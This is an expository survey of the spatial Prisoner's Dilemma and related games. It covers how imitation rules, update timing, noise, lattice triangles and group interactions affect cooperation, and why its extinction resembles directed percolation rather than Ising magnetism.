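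A square of nine cooperators can survive at values of T well above those at which it can grow. The player in the centre earns 8 and is a neighbour of all the others. The best-paid defector next to the square touches three cooperators and earns 3T. While T is below 8/3, the centre player therefore earns more than anyone else the players in the square could imitate, so all nine continue to cooperate, even the four in the corners, who earn only 3.

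Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, measured how often such patterns arise. The simulations used Nowak and May's rule without self-play on a board of 100 by 100 players, half of whom started as cooperators. Each value of T was tested in 1,000 runs of about 100 rounds. Cooperation averaged 43% at T = 1.60, 21% at 1.65 and 0.02% at 1.67. When T was above 5/3, all the surviving groups were filled rectangles at least three players on each side.

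These survivors are rare. An average of 0.02% is about two cooperators per board, and the smallest rectangle has nine, so fewer than one run in four can have ended with a rectangle. Yet a random start contains about twenty all-cooperator 3-by-3 squares. Most are lost because of other cooperators nearby. A defector who touches three cooperators in the square and two stray ones earns 5T, or 8.35 at T = 1.67, which is more than the 8 earned by the cooperator at the centre.

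Segovia-Martin also ran the model on random networks in which everybody has eight neighbours, but a player's neighbours are rarely linked to each other, so compact squares cannot form. The typical survivor is a star, in which one cooperator has eight cooperating neighbours, each with seven defecting neighbours. The outer cooperators earn 1 point, but they copy the hub, who earns 8, so an isolated star lasts for any T below 8. Cooperation fell at lower T than on the board, from about 92% at T = 1.10 to 19% at 1.45, because incomplete stars often failed to convert the hub's remaining defecting neighbours.

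The paper calls the collapse on the board kinetic, meaning that growing clusters run out of time or get blocked. It treats 5 − 3T as the speed at which a rectangle's edge advances, so growth would slow as T approaches 5/3. But under this rule any positive difference converts a whole row in one round, so a straight edge moves at full speed until T reaches 5/3 and then stops. The corner calculation shows that defectors can also grow just below that point, which is a simpler explanation for the low cooperation there. The many short-lived clusters in these runs look like the permanent turmoil that Nowak describes.

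Squares and stars both depend on players always copying their highest-earning neighbour. If players instead compared themselves with one neighbour at random, neither shape would last. At T = 1.7, a cooperator at the corner of a square earns 3 points, and four of its eight neighbours are defectors who earn more, so it would soon copy one of them.

### Does everybody have to move at once?

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected that real populations have no global clock. They repeated one of Nowak and May's experiments on a board of 99 by 99 players, with a single defector in the centre and cooperators everywhere else. When all players updated their strategies together, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May after 217 rounds. When players updated one at a time, everybody was defecting within about a hundred rounds.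 Huberman and Glance note that physicists had already seen synchronous updating distort simulations of Ising-like magnets.

Huberman and Glance do not state their value of T. It was probably between 9/5 and 2, because they included self-play and a single defector produces this kind of pattern only when cooperators and defectors can each invade the other.

In this range, updating players one at a time stops cooperators from advancing along straight edges, which is their main advantage. Suppose one defector on an edge switches to cooperation before its neighbours do. With self-play, the highest-scoring cooperators in its neighbourhood now earn 7. The defectors on either side of it have each gained a fourth cooperating neighbour and earn 4T, which is more than 7 whenever T is above 7/4. The new cooperator therefore returns to defection at its next turn. With synchronous updating, the whole row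 switches together, so this never happens.

The objection is much weaker at lower values of T. Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 with versions of the model that included chance, in which cooperators and defectors still coexisted. Nowak later showed a square of nine cooperators spreading through a population of defectors at T = 1.59 with players updating one at a time. Szabó and Fáth compare the two kinds of updating on the eight-neighbour board and find coexistence under both, but cooperators die out at a lower T with random updating.

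Random updating also removes some defectors. Isolated defectors that would stay put forever in the synchronous game start to wander, and when two of them meet, one usually disappears. The result no longer depends on the starting arrangement. Huberman and Glance themselves found that cooperation recovered when players moved one at a time but responded to out-of-date scores, and that longer delays led to more cooperation.

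Logit players are less sensitive to timing: as Auletta and colleagues proved, moving together leaves their average cooperation on a four-neighbour square lattice unchanged.

### Copying with mistakes

In another imitation rule, players don't all update at once. Each compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour and sometimes copies the neighbour even if it did worse. Szabó and Tőke simulated this rule in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), using square lattices with 200 to 1,000 players a side. Each player played against its four neighbours and itself.

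At a noise of K = 0.1, cooperators survived until the temptation T reached 1.8472. Raising K to 0.5 lowered that limit to 1.6644. Cooperators made up about half the population at K = 0.1 and T = 1.4, while at K = 0.5 defectors died out when T was below 1.2687.

Snapshots of the lattice show how each strategy dies out. Rare cooperators live in scattered colonies that drift, merge, split and sometimes vanish, and rare defectors form small gangs that move in the same way. A lone defector earns 4T, but once a neighbour copies it, each has only three cooperators to exploit and earns 3T. The cooperators beside them earn 4, three points from neighbours and one from self-play. If T is below 4/3, these cooperators earn more than the two defectors, so one defector soon switches back and the gang moves without growing. Gangs that collide can merge, and a single gang can die out by chance.

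Szabó and Tőke also simulated players with eight neighbours. Their cooperators disappeared before T reached 1.4 at each of three noise levels, whereas Nowak and May's cooperators survived up to T = 2 with the same neighbours and self-play.

### What self-play contributes

Self-play adds 1 to a player's payoff for cooperating. A player with n cooperating neighbours gets n + 1 by cooperating and nT by defecting. With four neighbours, cooperating therefore gives the higher payoff whatever the neighbours do, as long as T is below 5/4. In that range the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is unsurprising that everybody ends up cooperating.

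Cooperators do much worse without self-play. Szabó and Fáth report that at K = 0.4, with four neighbours, cooperators vanish at T = 1.07277. Defectors die out only below T = 0.952, which is outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. Full cooperation is so hard to reach because, without the extra point from self-play, cooperators next to a gang of two defectors earn 3, while the defectors each earn 3T, which is more for any T above 1.

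In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2005), Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki mapped the threshold for many noise levels, on lattices of up to 2,000 players a side. On the square lattice, the threshold is highest near K = 0.32 and falls to 1 as the noise becomes very small or very large, so cooperators do best with moderate noise. At T = 1.03, for example, Szabó and Fáth find that cooperators survive only if K is between 0.084 and 1.151.

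Hauert and Szabó studied the donation game on the same lattice with K = 0.1, measured in units of b − c. Cooperators died out when the cost c exceeded 2.1% of the net benefit b − c, so b had to be more than 48 times c for them to survive. Thus b affects whether cooperators survive when players imitate, although it makes no difference to logit players.

By these thresholds, cooperators would almost certainly die out in the straight-edge example with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, even though the cooperator on the edge earned 9 and the defector 8. Subtracting 1 from every payoff and dividing by 2 gives R = 1, P = 0, T = 2 and S = −0.5, and for imitators with equal numbers of neighbours this only rescales the noise. A temptation of 2 is far more than cooperators can withstand on the square lattice, even when S = 0. Real borders between the two strategies are ragged, and many defectors along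 them have two or three cooperators to exploit rather than one.

Simple approximations do not capture this. Mean-field theory ignores clusters and predicts that cooperators die out for any T above 1. The pair approximation tracks how often neighbours make the same choice, but not larger groups, and it overestimates cooperators' survival. In Hauert and Szabó's donation game, it puts the threshold at 29% instead of 2.1%. In the weak game, as noise disappears, it predicts survival up to T = 2, while the simulations give T = 1.

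### Why triangles help

Cooperators do poorly on the square lattice. Players also have four neighbours on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners, but Szabó and colleagues find that the threshold there rises as noise falls and reaches 3/2 at zero noise.

The reason is that cooperation can spread from one triangle to the next. Suppose the three players in one triangle cooperate and everyone else defects, so each cooperator earns 2. One of them, Ann, also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, Bob and Carl, who each earn T from Ann.

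1. Bob compares earnings with Ann and starts to cooperate, because 2 is more than T.
2. Ann now earns 3 and Bob earns only 1. Carl exploits both of them and earns 2T.
3. Bob may go back to defecting if he looks at Carl. But if Carl looks at Ann first, he starts to cooperate too, provided that 3 is more than 2T.
4. Once all three cooperate, Bob and Carl earn 2 each. The defectors beyond them earn T, so the new triangle is as secure as the old one.

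Step 3 requires T to be below 3/2, which matches the simulations. On the square lattice, Ann's neighbours are not linked to each other, so Bob and Carl could not support each other this way.

*Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma* (2009) independently found the same limit, reporting that cooperators on the kagome lattice disappear at about T = 1.5 when noise is very low (0.01). Below T = 1.5, many of the surviving cooperators belong to isolated groups of five, which are stable only if no other cooperators are close by.

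The number of triangles is less important than whether they connect. Szabó and colleagues tested a lattice of four-player groups, in which each player is linked to the other three and to one player in another group. It contains more triangles per player than the kagome lattice, but cooperation cannot pass from group to group through them, and the results are almost the same as on the square lattice. Cooperators also die out at low noise on cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles. They survive on the triangular lattice and on the square lattice with eight neighbours, where connected triangles cover the whole network.

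From these cases, Szabó and colleagues conjecture that imitators can sustain cooperation at zero noise only where connected triangles span the network. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009) reports similar behaviour on many other regular lattices of this type. The one known exception is a chain whose players are linked to their nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Connected triangles span this chain, but cooperators still die out as noise approaches zero.

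On an ordinary chain, where each player has two neighbours, clustering does not help cooperators. Where a run of cooperators meets a run of defectors, the last cooperator earns at most 1 and the first defector earns at least T. A chain of logit players always includes some cooperators, but a chain of imitators ends up with none unless chance copying eliminates the defectors first.

### Why copying escapes the one-half limit

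Cooperation among logit players stays below the one-half limit because cooperating never earns them more than defecting. An imitator on a square lattice compares its total payoff with one neighbour's, which depends partly on three players whom the imitator never plays against. If cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than defectors do, they can earn higher totals, and others will copy them. In Segovia-Martin's runs, about 94% of players cooperated over much of the range below T = 1.6.

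The benefit b affects imitators for the same reason. A cooperator cannot earn more by giving b to a neighbour, but if that neighbour also cooperates, b raises the neighbour's payoff and makes others more likely to copy it. Galam and Walliser called this part of the payoff altruistic, and the Ising energy leaves it out. A neighbouring defector also receives b, so cooperators need to stay together.

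Blume's theorem does not apply to imitation, because copying can favour moves that lower both the player's own payoff and the potential. For example, the edge defector who copied a cooperator went from 8 points to 3. Imitators also cannot bring back a strategy that has died out, whereas the Boltzmann distribution gives every arrangement some probability.

The contrast is clearest in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma without self-play, where the two rules favour opposite arrangements. Each pair of neighbouring cooperators lowers the potential by T − 1, which makes an arrangement less likely under the logit rule, while isolated cooperators cost nothing. With T = 1.05 and K = 0.4, values at which imitators can sustain cooperation on the square lattice, a revision has these chances of leaving a cooperator cooperating:

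| Cooperator's position | Logit rule | Imitation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alone among defectors | 50% | 7% |
| Four cooperating neighbours | 38% | 100% |

Cooperators cluster when players imitate their neighbors but stay apart when players use the logit rule. An Ising model with these payoffs would therefore produce the wrong spatial pattern even if its noise level gave the right share of cooperators.

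### Is living on a lattice good for cooperation?

Nowak and May's result encouraged the view that spatial structure helps cooperators in general. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli challenged this in 2004 with the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift that either can clear. Its payoffs have the same order as those of the hawk-dove game, T > R > S > P, so a driver whose partner won't dig does better to dig alone than to stay stuck. Cooperators therefore persist even in a well-mixed population. Hauert and Doebeli found that putting the players on a lattice often reduced the number of cooperators and sometimes eliminated them.

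Swapping P and S in the running example shows how this can happen. With T = 5, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0, a well-mixed population settles at one-third cooperators. If cooperators become rare, each still earns 1 per game, while defectors mostly meet each other and earn nothing, so cooperation recovers. On a square lattice, a lone cooperator earns 4 from its four games, but each of its neighbours earns 5 by exploiting it. Because it compares itself only with these neighbours, it tends to copy one of them and start defecting, even though cooperating was its best choice.

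Cooperators form compact groups in the Prisoner's Dilemma. EvoLudo, Hauert's online tutorial, shows that they form thin filaments in the snowdrift game, because players there do better by doing the opposite of their neighbours.

One reply is that the finding does not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, cooperators always die out in a well-mixed population, so a lattice cannot make things worse for them. Hauert compared several update rules in 2002 and found that space promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only for a small range of payoffs. The threshold of 1.07 on the square lattice supports both the benefit and its narrow range.

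Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Angel Sánchez made a broader criticism in 2009. They compared many games, networks and update rules, and concluded that the effect of spatial structure depends strongly on the update rule. Cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma benefit greatly when players copy their best neighbour, and much less when players compare themselves with one random neighbour. The results above fit this conclusion. Without self-play, cooperators on the eight-neighbour lattice survive up to T = 5/3 under Nowak and May's rule, and in small squares beyond it, but they die out at a lower T when imitation is noisy.

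Even the harm a lattice does to cooperation in the snowdrift game depends on whether players update together or one at a time. EvoLudo includes a version in which players inherit a probability of cooperating rather than a fixed choice. With payoffs that would give 30% cooperation in a well-mixed population, players on a lattice who all update together cooperate only about 10% of the time. EvoLudo reports that the lattice increases cooperation if they update one at a time.

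## Which kind of phase transition cooperation undergoes

As the temptation T rises, imitators on a square lattice cooperate less, until at a certain T the last cooperators die out. A magnet similarly loses its order as the noise rises. Physicists can test whether two such transitions are of the same kind by measuring how steeply cooperation and magnetization fall just before they reach zero. By this test, the loss of cooperation resembles the end of an epidemic more than the loss of magnetism.

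### Critical exponents

Close to a continuous transition, the share of cooperators usually follows a power of the distance to the threshold:

share of cooperators ∝ (threshold − T)^exponent

This power is a critical exponent. The threshold depends on the noise, the number of neighbours and other details, but the exponent usually stays the same. Systems that share all their critical exponents form a universality class. Hinrichsen (2000), in *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States*, traces the idea to experimentalists, who noticed that very different materials behaved alike near their transitions. As a system approaches its threshold, correlations extend over longer distances, so the details of individual interactions matter less. The exponents depend mainly on the number of dimensions, the range of the interactions and the symmetries.

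The smaller the exponent, the more abrupt the final fall:

| Transition | Exponent | Drop when the distance to the threshold halves |
|---|---|---|
| Ising model, two dimensions | 0.125 | 8% |
| Directed percolation, one dimension | 0.276 | 17% |
| Directed percolation, two dimensions | 0.583 | 33% |
| Directed percolation, well-mixed population | 1 | 50% |

The Ising value is exactly 1/8. With no field and with noise below Onsager's threshold, the magnetisation of the square lattice is

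m = [1 − 1/sinh⁴(2βJ)]^(1/8)

At a noise 1% below the threshold, m is already 0.69, so 84% of the spins point the same way. Nobody has solved directed percolation exactly, even on a line, so its exponents come from numerical work. The values in the table come from *Avalanche and spreading exponents in systems with absorbing states*.

### Magnets and epidemics

Directed percolation is named after water seeping through a porous material in only one direction. If time replaces that direction, the same mathematics describes the spread of an infection. In Hinrichsen's example, infected individuals either recover or infect their neighbours. If the infection spreads fast enough, it can last indefinitely in a very large population. Otherwise it dies out and cannot return, because only an infected individual can infect another.

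Among imitators, cooperation plays the part of the infection, and raising T works much like speeding up recovery. All-defect is the absorbing state.

A magnet heated past its threshold and then cooled becomes ordered again, although its spins may now point the other way. By contrast, if the temptation payoff T rises until no cooperators remain and then falls, imitators keep defecting. Cooperation would recover among logit players, because some of them always cooperate by chance.

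The Ising transition also needs a symmetry that the Prisoner's Dilemma lacks. With no field, the two ordered states are mirror images, so neither has an advantage. Exchanging the labels "cooperate" and "defect" swaps R with P and T with S, which would leave the payoff table unchanged only if R = P and T = S. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, R exceeds P and T exceeds S. Under the logit rule, this imbalance appears as the negative field that rules out Onsager's transition.

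In the early 1980s, Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger independently conjectured that directed percolation should be very common. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) lists four conditions for a transition to belong to this class. The transition must be continuous and lead into a single absorbing state, one positive quantity must describe it, interactions must be short-range, and there must be no extra symmetry or permanent irregularities. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but numerical evidence strongly supports it. *Universality classes in nonequilibrium lattice systems* adds that some systems with several absorbing states have the same exponents as directed percolation. This matters for imitators because a population of them has two absorbing states, all-defect and all-cooperate.

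### Measurements on lattices

Szabó and Tőke measured the exponent at both ends of the range of T in which cooperators and defectors coexist. At the upper end the cooperators die out, and at the lower end the defectors do:

| Noise K | Who dies out | Threshold T | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Cooperators | 1.8472 | 0.56 ± 0.03 |
| 0.5 | Cooperators | 1.6644 | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| 0.5 | Defectors | 1.2687 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |

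All three agree with the directed-percolation value of about 0.58 and are far from the Ising value of 0.125. The two absorbing states have separate thresholds with a wide range of coexistence between them, so only one absorbing state matters near each threshold. The drifting colonies of rare cooperators and gangs of rare defectors are also consistent with directed percolation, because they split, merge and vanish like outbreaks of a disease.

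In one case, at K = 0.1, the density of defectors near their own threshold did not follow a power law with a clear exponent. Szabó and Tőke attribute this to the rates at which gangs move, split and vanish, which change very unevenly with T at low noise. Their explanation is plausible, since the expected behaviour did appear at K = 0.5.

Approximations based on small groups of players are unreliable this close to a threshold because they cannot represent correlations that extend far beyond the group. Those that track groups of four or six players predict that cooperation falls linearly to zero, with an exponent of 1, while one that tracks groups of five predicts a jump.

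Szabó and Tőke's players also play against themselves, which weakens the dilemma. At T = 1.66, a player with no more than one cooperating neighbour earns more by cooperating than by defecting. A single exponent with an error of 5% or more does not fully rule out related universality classes. Villegas and Meloni (2026) test this more strictly in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, using several exponents and no self-play.

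### An equation for the density of cooperators

Villegas and Meloni begin by dividing the population into patches of Ω players and following the cooperating fraction ρ in each patch. Under the imitation rule it changes as

∂ρ/∂t = ρ(1 − ρ) tanh(βΔ/2) + D∇²ρ + √(ρ(1 − ρ)/Ω) η

Here Δ is a cooperator's average advantage over a defector per game, and β is the inverse noise multiplied by the number of games per player. Each part of the equation has a simple origin:

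- ρ(1 − ρ) is proportional to the chance that a player and the neighbour it looks at have different strategies, since otherwise copying changes nothing.
- tanh(βΔ/2) is the probability that a defector copies a cooperator minus the probability of the reverse.
- D∇²ρ describes how strategies spread between neighbouring patches.
- The last term is chance, with η as a random number that averages zero. Its size shrinks as patches get larger.

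The chance term vanishes when ρ reaches 0 or 1, which makes these states absorbing. In a magnet, by contrast, random flips continue even when all the spins agree. The payoffs enter only through Δ. They don't affect the size of the chance term, because the probabilities of copying in the two directions always add up to 1.

With R = 1 and P = 0, the ordinary two-player game has

Δ = S − (T + S − 1)ρ

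When cooperators are very rare, Δ is just S, because a lone cooperator meets only defectors. If S is negative, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a well-mixed population therefore loses its cooperators. If S is positive, they can spread from small numbers. For small ρ the equation becomes

∂ρ/∂t = g₁ρ + g₂ρ² − g₃ρ³ + D∇²ρ + chance proportional to √ρ

where g₁ = βS/2 and, for the two-player game, g₂ = −β(T + 2S − 1)/2. This is the standard equation for directed percolation when g₂ is negative, as it is near S = 0 for any T above 1. Clusters on a lattice alter the coefficients and move the threshold away from S = 0, but they should not change the form of the equation.

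The equation also shows why two absorbing states do not produce a different class here. With T above 1, a few defectors among cooperators earn more than the cooperators and spread, so all-cooperate is unstable and all-defect is the only absorbing state the population can settle into. The two states would be equivalent if players ignored payoffs and copied random neighbours, in which case the population would follow the voter model.

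To test this in two dimensions, Villegas and Meloni simulated players on triangular lattices with up to 4,096 sites a side. In one version, neighbours played the two-player game with T = 1.1. In the other, every interaction was a three-player game on one of the lattice's triangles. Most runs started with a single cooperator in a population of defectors, with S at its threshold value. They ran about 460 million of these for the two-player game and 46 million for the three-player game. Other runs started with half the players cooperating.

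At the threshold, each quantity should change as a power of time:

| Quantity | Two-player game | Three-player game | Directed percolation, 2D | Mean-field theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that some cooperators survive (falls) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.4505 | 1 |
| Average number of cooperators (grows) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.2295 | 0 |
| Squared radius of surviving colonies (grows) | 1.135 | 1.134 | 1.1325 | 1 |
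| Density from a half-cooperating start (falls) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.4505 | 1 |

The errors are 0.002 for the squared radius and 0.01 to 0.03 for the rest, so both games match directed percolation on every measure. At the threshold, when the elapsed time increases a hundredfold, the number of surviving colonies falls to about an eighth. The average survivor then has about 23 times as many cooperators, spread over an area about 180 times as large, so colonies become sparser as they grow.

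Changing from two-player to three-player games moved the threshold from S = 0.0375 to S = 0.262 but left the exponents unchanged. S is greater than P at both thresholds, so strictly speaking the payoffs are those of the hawk-dove game. At this noise level, cooperators on the triangular lattice die out before S is low enough to make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. For the Prisoner's Dilemma itself, the conclusion rests on the general argument and on earlier lattice simulations. Villegas and Meloni point out that their exponents agree with those known for the lattices that Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki mapped in 2005, where players did not play against themselves and S equalled P.

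### Sudden cooperation in groups of three

Some models produce a jump instead of a gradual change. In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 players who imitate others on random hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two players. Each player took part in an average of 20 games, some with two players and some with three. When enough of the games had three players, a state with many cooperators suddenly became possible.

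The payoffs explain this. In the two-player games, T was 1.5, S was −0.5, R was 1 and P was 0, so a player always scored 0.5 less by cooperating than by defecting. The same was true in the three-player games if the two partners made the same choice. But if one partner cooperated and the other defected, a player in the main example scored 2.5 more by cooperating.

Let δ be the share of games with three players. In a well-mixed population, the partners in such a game are split with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), so a cooperator's average advantage is

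Δ = −0.5 + 6δρ(1 − ρ)

Split partners are most common when half the population cooperates. Even then, Δ is positive only if δ is above 1/3. At δ = 1/2, it is positive when ρ is between 21% and 79%, which leads to two possible outcomes:

- If fewer than 21% of players cooperate at the start, cooperators earn less than defectors and die out.
- If more than 21% cooperate at the start, the population settles at 79% cooperation.

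The 21% is a critical mass, and it shrinks as the share of three-player games rises. At δ = 1/3, the cooperative state appears with half the population already cooperating, so Civilini and colleagues call the transition explosive. Their simulations closely matched these calculations.

Civilini and colleagues conclude that group interactions offer "a novel explanation for the survival of cooperation". Villegas and Meloni dispute this, arguing that three-player games only change the coefficients of the equation for ρ, in particular by making g₂ positive, so that each additional cooperator makes cooperation more profitable for the others. Anything else that makes g₂ positive should have the same effect.

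They demonstrate this with a model in which no event involves more than two participants. Players copy each other in pairs, with a slight bias set by S, and their encounters leave short-lived memories:

1. When two cooperators meet, they can leave a memory X. A defector who encounters X may start to cooperate.
2. When a cooperator and a defector meet, they can leave a memory Z. A cooperator who encounters Z may start to defect.
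3. When a defector encounters X, this can leave a memory Y, which may also lead a cooperator to defect.

All these memories fade at the same rate. In the long run, the density of X is ρ², which is also the probability that two randomly chosen players both cooperate. A defector who meets X therefore responds to two cooperators, but one step at a time rather than in a single game. With suitable rates, the model has exactly the same steady states as the mixture of two-player and three-player games.

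Villegas and Meloni divided all the payoff differences in Civilini and colleagues' main example by five, which does not change the steady states. Both models then reached 50% cooperation at δ = 1/3 and about 70% at δ = 0.4. For populations of 500 to 50,000 players, both models also needed the same critical mass. As the population grew, the range of starting fractions with an uncertain outcome narrowed around this value, with a width proportional to one over the square root of the number of players.

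This agreement is not very surprising, because Villegas and Meloni chose the rates to give the same steady states. It still shows that a sudden rise in cooperation or a critical mass does not prove that there are group interactions. Telling the two mechanisms apart would require data on individual encounters, for example from testing whether people respond differently to two cooperators at once and to two in succession. Villegas and Meloni accept that the mechanisms differ and claim only that the large-scale behaviour is the same. They tested the jump in well-mixed populations and on random networks, but not on a two-dimensional lattice.

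A simpler objection to calling this a way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma is also that defecting is no longer always best in the three-player game. With these payoffs, the game has equilibria in which two players cooperate and one defects. Cooperation survives because the three-player games sometimes reward it directly. If defecting gave a higher payoff even when one partner cooperated and the other defected, Δ would be negative at every ρ, and no number of three-player games could sustain cooperation in a well-mixed population.

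Varying S as well as δ puts gradual and sudden transitions in one diagram. With T = 1.1 and a gain of 0.5 from cooperating when one partner cooperates and the other defects, cooperation grows gradually from zero as S rises past zero if fewer than one game in eleven has three players. Above that share, cooperation jumps. The point where the two kinds of transition meet has its own exponents. In a well-mixed population, a hundredfold increase in the number of players makes cooperation last ten times as long before it dies out by chance at an ordinary threshold, and about 22 times as long at the meeting point.

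Comparable results hold for magnets. An energy term that rewards three spins for all pointing the same way is an exact sum of pair couplings, although it looks like a group interaction, because (1 + s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃)/4 equals 1 when all three spins agree and 0 otherwise.

### When cooperators form one connected cluster

Cooperators can be numerous and still form separate groups. Whether they form a single cluster spanning the lattice is a question about ordinary percolation, in which connections have no preferred direction and time plays no part. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Percolation on complex networks*, use the example of a submerged porous stone, whose core gets wet only if enough pores connect. Filling the sites of a square lattice at random produces a spanning cluster once about 59.3% of them are full.

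Yang, Rong and Wang (2014), in *Cooperation percolation in spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, looked for such clusters in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, on square lattices with up to 1,600 players a side. Players updated one at a time and copied the highest earner among themselves and their four neighbours. Under this rule, the final arrangement depends on the starting one, so Yang and colleagues varied the initial share of cooperators:

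| Temptation T | Initial share of cooperators needed for a spanning cluster | Class proposed by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4/3 | 75.5% | Ordinary percolation |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | 100% | None |
| 3/2 to 2 | 95.5% | Invasion percolation with trapping |
| Above 2 | 100% | None |

The first threshold is well above 59.3% because defectors convert some of the initial cooperators before the arrangement settles. Between T = 4/3 and 3/2, the descendants of a single defector eventually form a net across the lattice and cut the cooperators off from each other. At higher T, a spanning cluster becomes possible again if there are few initial defectors.

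Invasion percolation describes one fluid pushing another out of a porous material. With trapping, the advancing fluid cannot enter a pocket it has already surrounded. Yang and colleagues assigned the range from 3/2 to 2 to this class because, at the threshold, the largest cluster's share of the lattice shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of players raised to the power 0.082. The exponent for invasion percolation with trapping is 0.084. In the range below 4/3 they measured an exponent of 0.051, close to the 0.052 of ordinary percolation.

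These powers are hard to tell apart in practice. The largest lattice had 256 times as many players as the smallest. Over that range, the largest cluster's share would fall by about 25% if the power were 0.051 and by about 37% if it were 0.082. A small error in the threshold could account for much of this difference.

Later simulations found only one class. *Percolation in spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (2015) covers square, triangular and hexagonal lattices and assigns every observed transition to ordinary percolation. Li and colleagues describe these simulations as exhaustive and report their result as a correction of the earlier claim. Universality would also suggest a single class, since T changes how defectors spread locally but not the dimension or range of the interactions.

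This is compatible with directed percolation, which concerns whether any cooperators survive. The two questions can have different answers at the same T. Yang and colleagues do not settle whether their transition occurs under the noisy imitation rule, where the long-run state no longer depends on the starting share.

### Neighbours who switch together

*Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma*, by Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, describes a transition without any imitation. Players sit on a ring and play the donation game with both neighbours. At each step, the model picks one player at random, who revises in one of two ways:

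1. With probability p, the player forms a temporary coalition with a random neighbour. The two change their choices together if this makes at least one of them better off and neither worse off. If no such change exists, they do nothing.
2. Otherwise, the player acts alone and chooses the best reply to both neighbours, which is always to defect.

If two neighbouring defectors both start to cooperate, each receives b from the other and pays c twice, once for each neighbour. Each therefore gains b − 2c, whatever their other neighbours do. Pairs of defectors switch to cooperation when b is above 2c, and pairs of cooperators switch to defection when b is below 2c, because each then saves more than it loses. A mixed pair never changes, since any change would make the defector worse off.

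The benefit b does not affect what logit players choose in this game, but it matters when two players form a coalition, because each then cooperates only if the other does. The agreement ends when one of them revises their strategy alone, because that player then defects.

Bairagya and colleagues ran the model with 100 players, 500 times for each combination of b and p. If b was 2c or less, everyone ended up defecting, except when p was exactly 1. If b was above 2c and p was between 0 and 1, cooperation persisted. Cooperation therefore jumps when b rises past 2c at a fixed p, but it rises smoothly from zero when p increases at a fixed b above 2c.

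To calculate how much cooperation to expect, they used a pair approximation. Every coalition that switches also changes its links with the players on either side, so an exact calculation requires the probability of every row of four players. But the equations for rows of four involve longer rows, whose equations involve still longer ones. The pair approximation avoids these further equations by estimating the probabilities of longer rows from those of pairs. For example, the probability of the row cooperator, defector, defector, cooperator is approximately the probability of two neighbouring defectors times the square of the probability that a defector has a cooperator on a given side.

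This leaves two equations, one for the share of cooperators x and one for the share of mixed pairs. When b is above 2c, the solution for x is

x = [7p + 2 − √(4 + 12p − 15p²)] / (8p + 2)

| Probability p of forming a coalition | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 73% |

With b = 3 and c = 1, these predictions stayed within one standard deviation of the simulations for the whole range of p. Mean-field theory, which ignores pairs, does worse when coalitions are frequent. At p = 0.9 it gives 79%, because it leaves out how quickly coalitions use up neighbouring defectors. The remaining defectors mostly have cooperators on both sides, so they have no partner to switch with.

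The pair approximation was poor for imitators on a square lattice, but it is much better suited to a ring. On a ring, the players on either side of a pair have no other short connection, and the model has no threshold at which correlations become very long.

The benefit b does not appear in the formula for x. Coalitions respond only to whether b is above or below 2c, so cooperation is the same at b = 2.01c as at b = 200c. The jump at b = 2c follows directly from this rule and would occur even on a ring of four players. It is therefore not a collective effect like the ordering of a magnet, which strictly requires an infinite system. If coalitions sometimes made mistakes, as logit players do, and made fewer when more was at stake, cooperation would rise smoothly through b = 2c.

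When almost everybody defects, nearly every coalition creates two cooperators, who return to defecting as players revise alone. The share of cooperators is therefore close to 2p, so it rises smoothly from p = 0 with an exponent of 1. The transition is not directed percolation, however, because all-defect is no longer absorbing above b = 2c, where two defectors can start cooperating without a cooperator nearby.

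On other networks, a pair of defectors will switch to cooperation together only if b is greater than c times the number of neighbours of whichever has more. On a square lattice this means b > 4c, but a block of four defectors who switch together needs only b > 2c, since each then has two partners inside the block. The model assumes that forming such groups costs nothing and that members switch as agreed. Bairagya and colleagues expect that a cost would make cooperation less likely.

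### Why a chain can have a transition after all

The rule that an Ising chain has no phase transition above zero noise depends on the Boltzmann distribution, which gives every arrangement a nonzero probability. Chance flips can therefore always break up a run of agreeing spins from the inside.

This argument does not apply to models with absorbing states, because some changes in them have a probability of exactly zero. In an epidemic on a line, nobody in the middle of a healthy stretch can fall ill, so healthy stretches can change only at their ends. If the infection spreads fast enough, it moves back into these stretches before they join up, and it survives indefinitely on an infinite line. Directed percolation therefore has a transition in one dimension, with the exponent of 0.276 given in the table above.

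Imitators on an ordinary chain do not have a transition of this kind in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, because a cooperator at the end of a row of cooperators always earns less than the defector next to it. Such a transition is possible in principle, since imitators cannot adopt a strategy that none of their neighbours uses.

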